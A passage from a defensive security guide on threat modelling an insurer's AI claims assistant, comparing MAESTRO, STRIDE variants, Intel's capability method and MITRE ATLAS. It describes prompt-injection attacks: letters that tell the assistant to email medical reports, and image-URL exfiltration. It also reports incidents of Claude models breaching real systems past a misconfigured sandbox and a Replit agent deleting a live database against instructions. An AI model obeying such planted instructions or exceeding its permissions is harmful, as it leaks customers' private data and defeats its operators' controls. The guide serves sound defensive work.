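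The three can hide inside a single element. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. It could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, and private code. It could also propose changes in public, which gave it a way to publish what it had read. A team that looked for three separate boxes would miss this, so the search has to follow flows:

1. Mark every flow that brings untrusted content into the context.
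2. Mark every flow that brings in confidential or restricted content.
3. Mark every flow by which something the model writes can cause data to leave the company.
4. Find any context that all three can reach, following the arrows through stores as well as processes.

Following arrows through data stores matters because an instruction and the private data it could expose may arrive at different times. An instruction that the assistant reads on Monday may stay in a saved conversation until Thursday, when the handler's next question brings in the medical report.

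In the claims assistant, the index of claims files supplies both the untrusted content and the restricted content. The email tool is the most obvious way for restricted content to leave the system. Suppose a claimant's letter contains a line telling the assistant to email the whole file to a certain address. A handler later asks for help with a reply, the search returns that passage along with a medical report, and the model requests an email containing the report.

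Data can also leak through the handler's screen, which is a less obvious route. Web pages often load images from other computers, and an image's address can contain any text. An injected instruction could make the model include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with the customer's diagnosis. When the handler's browser tries to load the image, it sends the diagnosis to the attacker. Nobody has to click on anything, and the assistant doesn't need an email tool. OWASP makes the same point about retrieval systems in general, where access to sensitive documents and a displayed link can be enough to leak data.

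The insurer can look for the cheapest flow to remove.

| Flow removed | Effect on the theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text into the context | Stops it, since the attacker can't plant an instruction | The assistant can't read customers' letters |
| Restricted passages into the context | Protects those passages but not confidential ones | The assistant can't help with injury claims |
| Tool gateway to email system | Closes the email route | Handlers send every email themselves |
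| Remote images on the handler's screen | Closes the image route | Almost none |

The first two would remove most of the reason for having the assistant. Removing the flow from the tool gateway to the email system breaks the main path but keeps most of the benefit, because the assistant can still write a draft for the handler to check and send. Willison found that suppliers of AI products usually fix these flaws the same way, by closing the route by which data can leave.

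A draft is also safer than an approval button because only the handler's account can send it. With a button, the assistant's own credential can still send email, so a fault in the gateway could let a message through unapproved. Images need a separate fix. The screen should display plain text and load nothing from an outside address. It should also remove links, or at least show their full addresses, since a handler might click one.

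Restricting the assistant's emails to the address on the claim record would not always prevent a leak. If the other tool can edit that address, an injected instruction could change it and then request an ordinary-looking email. Even if the address is locked, the claimant may be the attacker and may want the insurer's private notes on suspected fraud.

Another approach is to limit which capabilities an agent combines instead of removing a particular flow. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may have two of Willison's three capabilities without human approval, but needs a person involved if it has all three. The drafts satisfy this rule, but filters that try to detect injected instructions don't. Willison is suspicious of suppliers who boast of catching 95% of attacks,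 since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A letter can cause the assistant to double a payment even if the assistant has no access to private data and no way to send data out, so the team should run a second search for paths from every untrusted flow to every action. In the claims assistant, this search finds a path from a customer's letter to the claim record, with the handler's approval as the only safeguard.

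### Drawing permissions instead of sequences

The claims assistant has only two tools, so someone could draw its possible sequences of tool calls. An agent with *k* tools has *k* + *k*² + … + *kⁿ* sequences of up to *n* calls. With up to four calls, two tools give 30 sequences and ten tools give 11,110, not counting the different addresses, amounts and search terms each call might contain. OWASP accepts that designers can't list every path through such a system, and recommends checks and monitoring while the agent runs as well as threat modelling beforehand.

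A team can draw permissions instead. Each tool gets one arrow for everything its credential allows it to read, one for everything it can change, and one for everywhere it can send data, so ten tools need at most thirty arrows. If one tool can change something that another reads, the team connects the two tools. Data can move only where permissions allow, so following the arrows covers sequences of any length. The trick with the claimant's email address becomes visible once the diagram has an arrow from the editing tool to the address field and another from that field to the email tool.

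The arrows should show everything the tool's credential permits, even if the tool's description is narrower. The insurer's editing tool is meant for notes on the claim the handler has open, but its credential may allow changes to every field of every claim. Limiting the credential to those notes removes most of the arrows and also reduces accidents. According to Help Net Security, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could have used the same permissions.

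This method produces false alarms because it includes paths that no agent would take. It can also miss dangerous permissions that look harmless. In Cursor, a tool for programmers, an attacker could change the agent's environment so that pre-approved commands did something else. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's output could redefine the limits of its sandbox. The team should therefore also draw an arrow to any setting that affects a permission and that the agent can change.

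### MAESTRO and other layered schemes

Layered schemes group the parts of an agent by type and look for threats within each group, then across groups. The best known is MAESTRO, which has seven layers. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The layer names in the middle column come from Leath and Huang's 2026 article on applying MAESTRO, except the second, which comes from Kumar's *MAESTRO*.

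| Layer | Name | Parts of the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation models | Hosted model |
| 2 | Data operations | Claims files, indexes, saved conversations |
| 3 | Agent frameworks | Context assembly, tool descriptions, tool gateway |
| 4 | Deployment infrastructure | The insurer's and supplier's servers |
| 5 | Observability | Monitoring service, prompt logs |
| 6 | Compliance | Rules on access and retention |
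| 7 | Agent ecosystem | Email system, claims database, any outside tools |

Leath and Huang built the scheme into TITO, a program that reads an application's code and looks for threats. They tried it on an agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. In four of the threats, data crossed a boundary unchecked. Each looked minor alone, but together they meant nothing checked a user's text between the chat window and the database.

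That result supports looking across components, but it doesn't show that the layers are necessary. A diagram of permissions would contain the same path, because the model's output could reach every tool. The layers are also loosely defined. Leath and Huang put action execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another, and Kumar's sixth layer is orchestration, not compliance. TITO mostly covers layers 1 to 3, since the others depend on things that don't appear in the code.

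OWASP's *Agentic AI* recommends considering MAESTRO but doesn't follow it. It says that a formal method can put newcomers off and that MAESTRO also covers older threats OWASP deals with elsewhere. Instead, it starts from a diagram of an agent's components and explains the threats to each. *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a playbook based on another OWASP guide, treats MAESTRO as a supplement to OWASP's list of threats. In 2026 OWASP's advice moved further towards controls outside the model. The AI Exchange now tells developers to enforce access rules in the surrounding systems instead of in prompts, and to refuse tool access by default. OWASP (2026) has also announced an Agent Control Standard.

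For an application the size of the insurer's, it is better to draw permissions than layers, because engineers can change permissions but not layers. The seven layers work better as a checklist once the drawing is finished. Anyone checking layer 5 would have to ask about the monitoring service, which a diagram of the assistant's main job could easily omit. Layers may be more useful in a company with many agents, where different teams run the models, the servers and the tools.

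### When the diagram differs from the deployment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

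Someone should therefore test that data can't flow where the diagram has no arrow. Tufts University's guide lists the diagram as the first thing to check when the work is finished. The insurer's engineers can try to reach an outside website from the server that runs the tool gateway. They can also try the editing tool's credential on a claim that the handler hasn't opened, and use a test account to search for passages from a claim it has no right to see. If any of these attempts succeeds, they should fix the deployment or add the arrow.

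The diagram will also go out of date. Leath and Huang, who both work for a scheme they promote, call this "threat model drift". Among the causes they list are a new tool, an edited system prompt and a different memory store. TITO can compare the threats before and after a proposed code change and show developers only the new ones. A team could do the same comparison by hand for a system as small as the claims assistant.

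Checking the insurer's own code wouldn't catch a change at a supplier. Help Net Security reports that a connector called postmark-mcp went through fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added one line that sent data to an outsider. That update made every diagram that included the connector wrong, although the companies using it had changed nothing. The insurer should keep each outside tool at a set version, and have someone review the tool's permissions and connections again before accepting a new version.

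## Deriving and ranking threats from the inventory

The team can now use the diagram of where the insurer's content goes, and the inventory of who owns it and how much harm it could do, to work out which threats apply. Three methods start from facts about the system: OWASP's decision questions, versions of STRIDE adapted to AI, and Intel's method of comparing an attacker's capabilities with the requirements of each attack. A published list of attacks on AI would be a poor substitute, since many of the entries concern training data and weights that the insurer doesn't have.

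### OWASP's decision questions

OWASP's AI Exchange lists questions about a system, and each answer adds threats or rules them out. Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* similarly starts by separating organisations that train their own model from those that operate someone else's and those that call one over the internet. The insurer's answers to OWASP's main questions are as follows.

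| Question | Insurer's answer | Effect on the list of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model? | The supplier | Removes poisoning of the insurer's own training data, but the supplier could deliver a model that someone has tampered with |
| Who runs the model? | The supplier | Makes the supplier responsible for preventing changes to the running model |
| Does the application insert data into the input? | Yes | Adds theft or manipulation of that data |
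| Could any of that data be untrusted? | Yes, outsiders' letters | Adds indirect prompt injection |
| Does the model classify things, such as spam or fraud? | No | Removes evasion, in which someone disguises an input so that the model misjudges it |
| Is the model the insurer's intellectual property? | No | Removes theft of the model |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes, up to restricted | Adds leaks from the supplier or from logs |
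| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, through two tools | Increases the harm that manipulation could do |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Adds output containing harmful links or code |

OWASP also tells every team to consider resource exhaustion, in which people overuse a model until it becomes slow or expensive.

Some answers only change who has to deal with a threat. Preventing tampering with the hosted model, for example, is the supplier's job. Other answers remove the threat. An attack that extracts training data doesn't matter to a company whose training data isn't sensitive, and OWASP reports many cases of organisations protecting themselves against threats that don't matter to them. Membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, is a concern only if being in the data is itself sensitive, as in OWASP's example of a model trained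 on the histories of criminals.

The insurer can use its classifications to remove threats in the same way. Its policy documents are public, so their disclosure isn't a threat. They are also trusted, so tampering stays on the list. OWASP says that indirect prompt injection can remain theoretical if a company worries only about leaks and its system can't send data to an attacker. Indirect prompt injection stays on the insurer's list because an injected instruction could also change a claim record.

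Removing threats this way is risky because one wrong label can hide a real threat. The team should write the reason beside each threat it removes, such as "policy documents are public". If someone later adds draft terms for an unannounced product to the document library, that reason no longer holds and the threat applies again. Evasion would also apply again if the insurer asked the model to flag suspicious claims, because a fraudster could word a claim to avoid the flag.

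OWASP's questions cover only threats to AI-specific assets, so the team still has to consider a stolen password for the claims database. The questions also give little detail about where in a particular system an attack could happen. Searching the diagram with STRIDE helps with both problems.

### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

Researchers have twice adapted STRIDE to AI under the name STRIDE-AI. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extends a method the pair first presented in 2021, when most companies used machine learning for classification or prediction. A team uses failure mode and effects analysis to identify what each asset is for and how it could fail, then matches each failure to a security property and each property to a STRIDE category.

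Mauri and Damiani redefined the properties for machine learning. For example, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a service that answers every request with nonsense counts as unavailable. Their definition of confidentiality for training data compares two models. Suppose a company trains model *F* on a dataset *f* that includes one person's record *e*. It then trains *F′* on the same data with *e* replaced by a random record *r*:

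*f′* = *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

The dataset is confidential if, for every record *e*, observing *F* reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′*. In other words, including a person's record in the training data shouldn't help anyone learn about that person.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a solar energy company's system for predicting equipment failures. An attacker could corrupt its training data by adding false readings or changing the labels on genuine ones. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, so Mauri and Damiani deleted the branch for false readings. They kept the branch for changed labels because the company adds labels after the devices sign the data. A control can therefore remove a threat only if it acts at the right point in the data flow.

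Their tables omit some threats. The entry for labelled training data lists spoofing and tampering but not information disclosure, even though the detailed definition of confidentiality is about training data. The entry for raw data omits tampering, even though one of the attacks described beside it secretly modifies raw data. A team that treated the tables as complete would miss both threats.

The 2026 framework by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz has the same name as the earlier work but doesn't cite it. It gives each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI. For each category, the last column of the table below gives a threat to the claims assistant that the new meaning leaves out.

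| STRIDE category | Meaning in the 2026 framework | Threat it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model service to collect prompts | A forged letter from a customer's doctor |
| Tampering | Poisoning training data or the model | Someone rewriting the system prompt |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | A handler denying having approved an edit |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model | A handler seeing another customer's file |
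| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Someone deleting the search index |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting past the model's safety training | The editing tool changing a claim that the handler can't open |

These meanings are too narrow for a company that rents its model, because most of them concern the model or its training. The framework treats an injected email as a way of getting past safety training, which fits an email that makes a chatbot produce prohibited content. But an injected request to increase a payment may look like an ordinary edit that the model has no reason to refuse. The insurer should use the original six categories and treat the AI-specific meanings as extra examples.

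*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE to cover prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool use. STRIDE's original categories can also be too broad for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) divides tampering into changes to the text that enters the prompt and tampering that affects what the agent executes. Different software handles each, so they need different fixes. At the insurer, tampering in the prompt is best addressed in context assembly, and tampering in a tool request at the tool gateway.

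STRIDE also has older weaknesses. *TRACE* (2026) notes that it produces too many threats for complex diagrams, depends on the quality of the diagram and doesn't rank the threats. STRIDE also doesn't cover who took an action or whether anyone authorised it. This matters for the claims assistant because its credential allows the edit whether a handler or a stranger's letter prompted it.

No single method seems to cover every threat. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat modelling methods on processes that use generative AI. The methods did best on prompt injection and poisoned data or models, though one didn't identify prompt injection in any process. They had limited coverage of agents' behaviour and unsafe uses of output, and none identified leakage of the system prompt.

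### Nine things an attacker can do to an asset

Someone who emails the insurer can add text to a claims file but can't read or change the rest of it, so neither "write access" nor "no access" describes this ability accurately. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel therefore replace the categories of read and write access with nine adversary capabilities. A stronger capability usually implies some weaker ones.

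| Capability | Meaning | Example at the insurer | Also gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An engineer reads the entire claims index | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | A handler sees a few passages | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its effects | An employee guesses a diagnosis from the team handling the claim | Nothing more |
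| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | An outsider counts encrypted requests to the supplier | Nothing more |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change anything in it | An administrator replaces the system prompt | Every other capability except monitor |
| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it within limits | An employee edits notes on some claims | Partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute |
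| Influence | Affect it indirectly | A customer's letter affects an answer | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | A stranger's email enters a claims file | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Withhold | Prevent others from using it | An attacker overloads the search service | Nothing more |

The implications are deliberately cautious. The team assumes that an attacker who can overwrite a file can also read it, unless there is a reason to rule that out. In practice, write access doesn't always include read access.

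Capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to another. Someone who controls a tool's description can change that text however they like, but can only contribute to the complete input, because they can't change the user's question or other material. Someone who controls the complete input can only influence the output, because the model still determines the answer.

### Matching capabilities to attacks

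The Intel method next combines these capabilities into an adversary footprint, which lists every capability an attacker could gain over each asset. Some come from vulnerabilities the team has found, and others are assumptions about components from outside suppliers. Separately, security specialists build a knowledge base that breaks each known attack into the assets involved and the minimum capability an attacker needs over each one.

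An attack is in scope only if the footprint meets every requirement. If *F* is the footprint and *R* is the set of requirements, both written as pairs of an asset and a capability, the test is:

attack in scope ⇔ for every (*a*, *r*) in *R*, there is an (*a*, *c*) in *F* where *c* equals or implies *r*

One unmet requirement is enough to exclude an attack, and the team records which one it was.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor attack on a filter that blocks racist or extremist adverts. The attacker gets images with a faint pattern into the training data, labelled as harmless. The filter learns to treat any image with that pattern as harmless, so the attacker adds it to a racist advert. The attack has two requirements:

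- **Training data:** contribute.
- **Images submitted to the finished filter:** make limited changes.

The attacker needs both the poisoned training data and a way to submit adverts. The pattern does nothing without the poisoned data, and an attacker who can't submit adverts, perhaps because they can't afford the advertising space, can't use the backdoor.

The knowledge base lists only "contribute" as the access an attacker needs to training data, because there are several ways to poison it. An attacker could make limited changes by subtly altering images in a public dataset or in the company's storage. An attacker who compromised the software that prepares images during training could make arbitrary changes, because people rarely review those temporary copies. An attacker could also submit new images to a system that collects data for retraining, without access to anyone else's images. If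 the knowledge base listed "make limited changes" instead, a company that blocked all edits to its existing data would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The company could have a second model check the filter's decisions instead of fixing the weakness that lets the attack in. This may be cheaper than cleaning the data and retraining.

As written, the test can combine capabilities that belong to different people. If an employee could poison the data and an unrelated advertiser could submit images, a single footprint would put an attack that requires both in scope, even though neither person could carry it out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise identifying what each type of adversary could do. The simplest way is to keep a separate footprint for each type, plus a combined one for any adversaries who might plausibly work together.

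### An injected email in the claims assistant

In a hypothetical car accident claim, the other driver disputes the claimant's injuries and wants to see their medical report. The driver has no account at the insurer but can send emails that staff add to the claims file. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the report to the driver's address.

| Requirement | How the driver could meet it | Met? |
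|---|---|---|
| Contribute to the claims file | Staff file the email | Yes |
| Contribute to the assembled context | A handler's question retrieves the email | Yes |
| Influence the model's tool request | The model may follow the instruction | Yes |
| Partially inspect an outgoing email | The email tool sends the report to the driver | Yes, if the tool can send messages by itself |

If the insurer changes the email tool so that it only saves drafts, the driver can no longer meet the last requirement without a handler's help. The team can lower the threat's likelihood and record that the attack now depends on a person's mistake. It should still keep the threat, because a busy handler might send the draft without reading it.

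The team can use the same footprint to test other attacks without analysing the whole system again. To get a payment reduced, the driver would again need to contribute to the context and influence a tool request, but would also need to make limited changes to the claim record. The editing tool would allow those changes if a handler approved them.

The attack works only if the medical report and the driver's email are in the same context, or if the model can retrieve the report afterwards. The method has no obvious place for this condition, because it describes the system rather than something the attacker can do to an asset. The team can find the condition on the data-flow diagram and should add it to the requirements.

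The weakest sufficient capability is also easy to get wrong. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attack on an agent that writes software. The attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of a company's private packages, then prompts the agent to use that name. The agent adds it to the project's dependency list without specifying the private source, and the build software downloads the malicious version. According to the paper, the attacker needs write access to the dependency list. But the agent makes the edit, so the attacker only needs to influence the list. A team that copied the paper's requirement would wrongly exclude attackers without write access. The paper's case studies mostly use plain "read", "write" and "execute" instead of the nine capabilities, which makes such mistakes easier to make.

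### Recording assumptions about suppliers

The insurer can't inspect its supplier's training process or servers. For bought components, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the same nine capabilities to record what an attacker might have done before the component arrived. Assuming the worst about every component would put nearly every attack in scope, so the team limits what the attacker could have done and justifies each limit with evidence such as records of the component's origin, the producer's reputation, or how widely other people have used and studied it.

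The insurer's entries might look like this.

| Component | What someone might be able to do | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's training data | Contribute | The model probably learned from public web pages, which anyone can write |
| Hosted model as it runs | Nothing that would change it | The supplier has a good reputation and accepts responsibility in the contract |
| Prompts at the supplier | Partially inspect | The contract lets the supplier's staff review some prompts for abuse |
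| Conversations at the monitoring service | Inspect | The company's staff can read them |

The first entry means the insurer can't rule out a backdoor in the hosted model. Someone who planted a trigger phrase on public web pages could later put the phrase in a letter to the insurer.

Other teams can reuse assumptions about how a supplier made a component, provided someone checks that the reasons for them still hold. Suppliers could also describe their guarantees in these terms without revealing how their systems work. But reputation and popularity are weak evidence, since a publisher can make a harmless component malicious, as happened with the postmark-mcp connector. The insurer should note which attacks each assumption excludes, so it knows which ones to reconsider if the assumption is false.

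### Starting from known attacks with MITRE ATLAS

Another approach is to begin with attacks and ask whether each could work on the system. The best-known source is ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a collaboration with companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

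A team using ATLAS takes one attack and looks for a way to carry out each step on its own product, from initial research on the target to the final theft or damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this top-down analysis. They argue that it requires too much knowledge of other companies' systems and that teams have to re-examine the product for every new attack. In their bottom-up analysis, a team examines each product once and compares the results with many attacks.

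Bottom-up analysis can save a company with many products a lot of work. With ten products and fifty attacks, top-down analysis means considering 500 combinations. Bottom-up analysis requires ten footprints and fifty knowledge base entries. Software can then make the 500 comparisons, and the Intel team has written a program that does this. The insurer would save much less because it has only one assistant, and someone would first have to write the entries. In 2025, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still building their knowledge base.

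Attack catalogues also provide things an asset list can't, such as evidence of what attackers do. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, to ATLAS techniques. It identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks, even if they target different assets.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, and suggest that ATLAS could add asset requirements to its entries. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes a way to combine them for a healthcare assistant. The researchers applied STRIDE to each element of a data-flow diagram, then listed attacks from ATLAS, OWASP's top ten and ordinary infrastructure threats, and assigned them to eight security boundaries in the system. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine says ATLAS helps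 identify what can go wrong, but that a taxonomy isn't enough by itself.

For the claims assistant, OWASP's questions are the best place to start because they quickly rule out attacks on training and weights. The team can then use STRIDE to search the diagram for threats, including repudiation, which doesn't fit any of the nine capabilities. It can keep the Intel method for attacks that involve several assets, such as the injected email, and afterwards check recent ATLAS case studies for attacks it missed.

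### Likelihood, impact and scale

A common way to rank threats is to combine their likelihood with their impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

*risk* = *likelihood* × *impact*

A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. Likelihood mostly reflects how easy the attack is. In the chatbot test, an injected email initially scored 4 × 5 = 20. After the fixes, it scored 2 × 5 = 10, a medium risk.

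That lower score may be too reassuring, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had the 15% chance of success that remained after the fixes, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Real attempts aren't fully independent, but the calculation shows why the success rate for a single attempt can mislead. The scale also rates a very difficult but catastrophic attack as low, with a score of 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial nuisance that anyone could cause.

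Mauri and Damiani used an older scoring system called DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Their three threats scored 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all medium, so the ratings did little to separate them. They acknowledge that DREAD is subjective and can give inconsistent results, and recommend it only for quick preliminary assessments.

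Likelihood also varies between systems, so a team shouldn't copy scores from a catalogue. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a model's computing resources as more severe when the attacker needs no special privileges than when the attacker needs high ones. OWASP's list of factors includes attackers' access, tools, motives and fear of getting caught. A patient usually has no reason to fool a system that diagnoses skin disease, but OWASP points out that someone seeking compensation might, and the insurer deals with such people every day.

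Microsoft argued in 2026 that multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for AI systems at massive scale. It recommended using impact to set priorities and likelihood to decide how to respond. Severe threats need attention even if they are rare. A company can rely on people to review and escalate rare failures, but needs automated controls for frequent ones.

The number of times a one-in-a-million failure happens depends on the scale of use. In a service that handles 50 million interactions a day, the failure would happen about 50 times a day. If each of the insurer's 200 staff asks 20 questions a day on 250 working days a year, it would happen there about once a year.

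| | Large service | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 50,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected failures per day | 50 | 0.004 |
| Expected failures per year | 18,250 | 1 |

The large service is practically certain to have the failure every day, so calling it "unlikely" would be a serious mistake. In Microsoft's example, a one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times a day, which would require billions of interactions a day. The insurer has about a 63% chance of at least one such failure in a year. If the rate were one in 100 million, it would expect one failure a century, so likelihood still helps the insurer distinguish between threats.

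Part of Microsoft's objection disappears if a company measures likelihood as expected failures per year instead of the chance per interaction, because multiplication then takes scale into account. But very low rates are hard to measure. A team that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. It would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million. These calculations also apply only to accidental failures, not to an attacker who writes the letter most likely to cause one.

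Microsoft's advice has a drawback at the insurer, where so many threats involve medical records that most would get top priority. The team can group threats by impact, then use likelihood to order each group and choose the response. If one in 2,000 answers includes a detail from another customer's file, there will be about two such leaks a day. Asking handlers to report them wouldn't be enough, so the insurer needs a filter in the search software.

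### The claims assistant's threats

The table applies this ranking to the insurer's main threats. The likelihoods are the team's judgements, and each owner can challenge them.

| Threat | What it requires | Impact | Likelihood | Main response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search shows a handler another customer's medical details | Partially inspect the claims index, perhaps by accident | High | Frequent | Check the handler's access inside the search | Head of claims |
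| The monitoring company's staff read medical details | Inspect the copied conversations | High | Frequent | Stop sending restricted conversations without approval | Head of claims |
| An outsider's letter makes the assistant send out a medical report | Contribute to the claims files | High | Occasional | Save emails as drafts and block remote images | Head of claims |
| An outsider's letter makes the assistant change a payment | Contribute to the claims files | High | Occasional | Limit the editing tool to notes on the open claim | Head of claims |
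| Someone steals the credential for editing claims | Inspect the credential | High | Rare | Keep it in the secret store and restrict what it can change | Head of claims |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | Make limited changes to it | High | Rare | Require approval and log every change | Product manager |
| A handler denies approving an edit | No matching capability | Moderate | Occasional | Record approvals under the handler's own account | Head of claims |
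| A new model version gives worse answers | No attacker | Moderate | Occasional | Repeat the tests before adopting it | Product manager |
| Someone overloads the assistant | Withhold it | Moderate | Rare | Limit use and let handlers work without it | Product manager |

The team also lists the threats it removed, including disclosure of the policy wording, theft of the model and evasion, and gives the reason for each. The engineers can build most of the responses in the table now, but blocking restricted conversations would also remove records they use to find faults. The head of claims must therefore decide which conversations the insurer needs to log and how long anyone may keep them.

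## Deciding how long to keep prompt logs

The head of claims asks four colleagues how long the insurer should keep records of the assistant's conversations. The engineering manager wants 90 days, to compare answers before and after a new model version. The security team wants three years, because a forged letter may go unnoticed until an auditor questions the payment. The data protection officer wants the records deleted within a month. The insurer's lawyer wants to keep everything about disputed claims and as little as possible about the rest.

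They disagree mainly because each is thinking of a different part of the record. For the physiotherapy question, a complete record would hold the time, the handler's name, the system prompt, the question, a medical report, a customer's email and the assistant's answer. The security team needs to know which documents reached the model and who approved what, but it rarely needs to read the diagnosis. Microsoft advises companies to log prompts and context, attribute each action clearly and keep audit trails that investigators can use, but it doesn't suggest how long to keep the records.

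If the insurer stores the record as a single block, the rules for combining labels make all of it restricted and untrusted, including the time of day. The insurer then has to choose between deleting harmless parts too early and keeping the medical report too long.

### What a longer period costs

A leak exposes whatever a company holds on the day, so the potential damage grows in proportion to the retention period:

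*records held* = *records per day* × *days kept*

The log's value as evidence is limited, because it can cover at most all of a company's incidents. Suppose the insurer discovers half of its incidents within 60 days, half of the remainder in the next 60, and so on. If it keeps records for *T* days, the share of incidents whose original record still exists when it discovers them is 1 − 0.5^(*T*/60). At 4,000 questions per working day, the insurer creates a million records a year.

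| Period | Records held | Incidents with a surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82,000 | 29% |
| 90 days | 247,000 | 65% |
| 180 days | 493,000 | 88% |
| 1 year | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 3 years | 3,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

On these figures, keeping logs for 90 days instead of 30 triples the exposure and roughly doubles the evidence. Keeping them for three years instead of one also triples the exposure but adds almost no evidence. The 60-day figure is invented, and a few frauds probably take much longer to surface than this pattern allows, so the security team has a better case for three years than the last row suggests, but only for the parts of the record that investigators would use.

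### Logs that leaked

On 29 January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had been open to anyone on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An outsider could also run commands on the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company.

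The entries went back only to 6 January, so a 30-day deletion rule would not have removed any of them. Keeping chats and keys out of an operational log would have helped much more. A deletion schedule might have made more difference at McKinsey, where staff had used their assistant since 2023 and, by CodeWall's count, built up tens of millions of messages.

Copies held by outside companies leak too. In November 2025, OpenAI told users of its developer platform that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. A similar theft from the insurer's monitoring company would be far worse, because it would expose whole conversations.

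### Splitting the record

The first step is to divide the record into parts that can have different rules. These parts are slightly narrower than the entries in the OWASP AI Exchange's list of assets, and each inherits the label and owner of its content's source.

| Part | Example | Label | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Time, handler, claim number, model version | Confidential, trusted | Head of claims |
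| Template version | "Claims prompt, version 41" | Internal, trusted | Product manager |
| User text | The question about physiotherapy | Internal, trusted, unless the handler pasted it | Head of claims |
| Retrieved passages | Medical report, customer's email | Label of each source document | Owner of each document |
| Tool requests and results | Old and new text of a claim note, and the approval | Restricted, untrusted until a handler approves | Owner of the tool's credential |
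| Output | Draft reply to the customer | Label of the whole context | Head of claims |

Metadata can reveal sensitive information. If the log records that the search returned a file named "psychiatric assessment", anyone who reads the entry learns something about the customer without opening the file. The insurer should log document numbers instead of file names. The claim number still connects the entry to a person, so the metadata is classified as confidential rather than internal.

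With the parts defined, the team works through the following steps.

1. **Separate the parts when writing the log.** The application puts each part in its own field and links the fields with a random record number. Taking apart a block of old text later is slow and unreliable.
2. **Copy the label and owner from the source.** The software can do this automatically for everything except what people type.
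3. **Write down a purpose for each part.** "It might be useful" is too vague. "Find out which document caused a wrong answer" is specific enough for someone to judge whether the log needs the whole document.
4. **Decide who may read each part.** An engineer who can't open a claims file could otherwise read its contents in the log. Most engineers need only metadata and template versions, and can ask for more when they have a particular fault to fix. The log should also record who has read it.
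5. **Set the period from the purpose.** If two purposes need different periods, only the part that serves the longer purpose stays for the longer period.
6. **Store a reference instead of a copy** wherever the source will still exist.
7. **Delete on schedule in every copy,** and check that it happened.

In step 5, the retention period depends on how long the record is needed, not on its label. The insurer needs the record of a handler approving a payment for years, even though it is labelled restricted, while nobody will need a question about office hours next month, even though it is only labelled internal. The label determines how much protection the record needs while it exists and how good the reason for keeping it has to be.

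Reviewing each purpose for keeping logs can also shorten the retention period. The engineering manager wanted 90 days of conversations to compare model versions. A fixed set of test questions would work better because both versions can be given the same questions. The conversations could then be kept for 30 days, which is enough for investigating faults.

### References and what they lose

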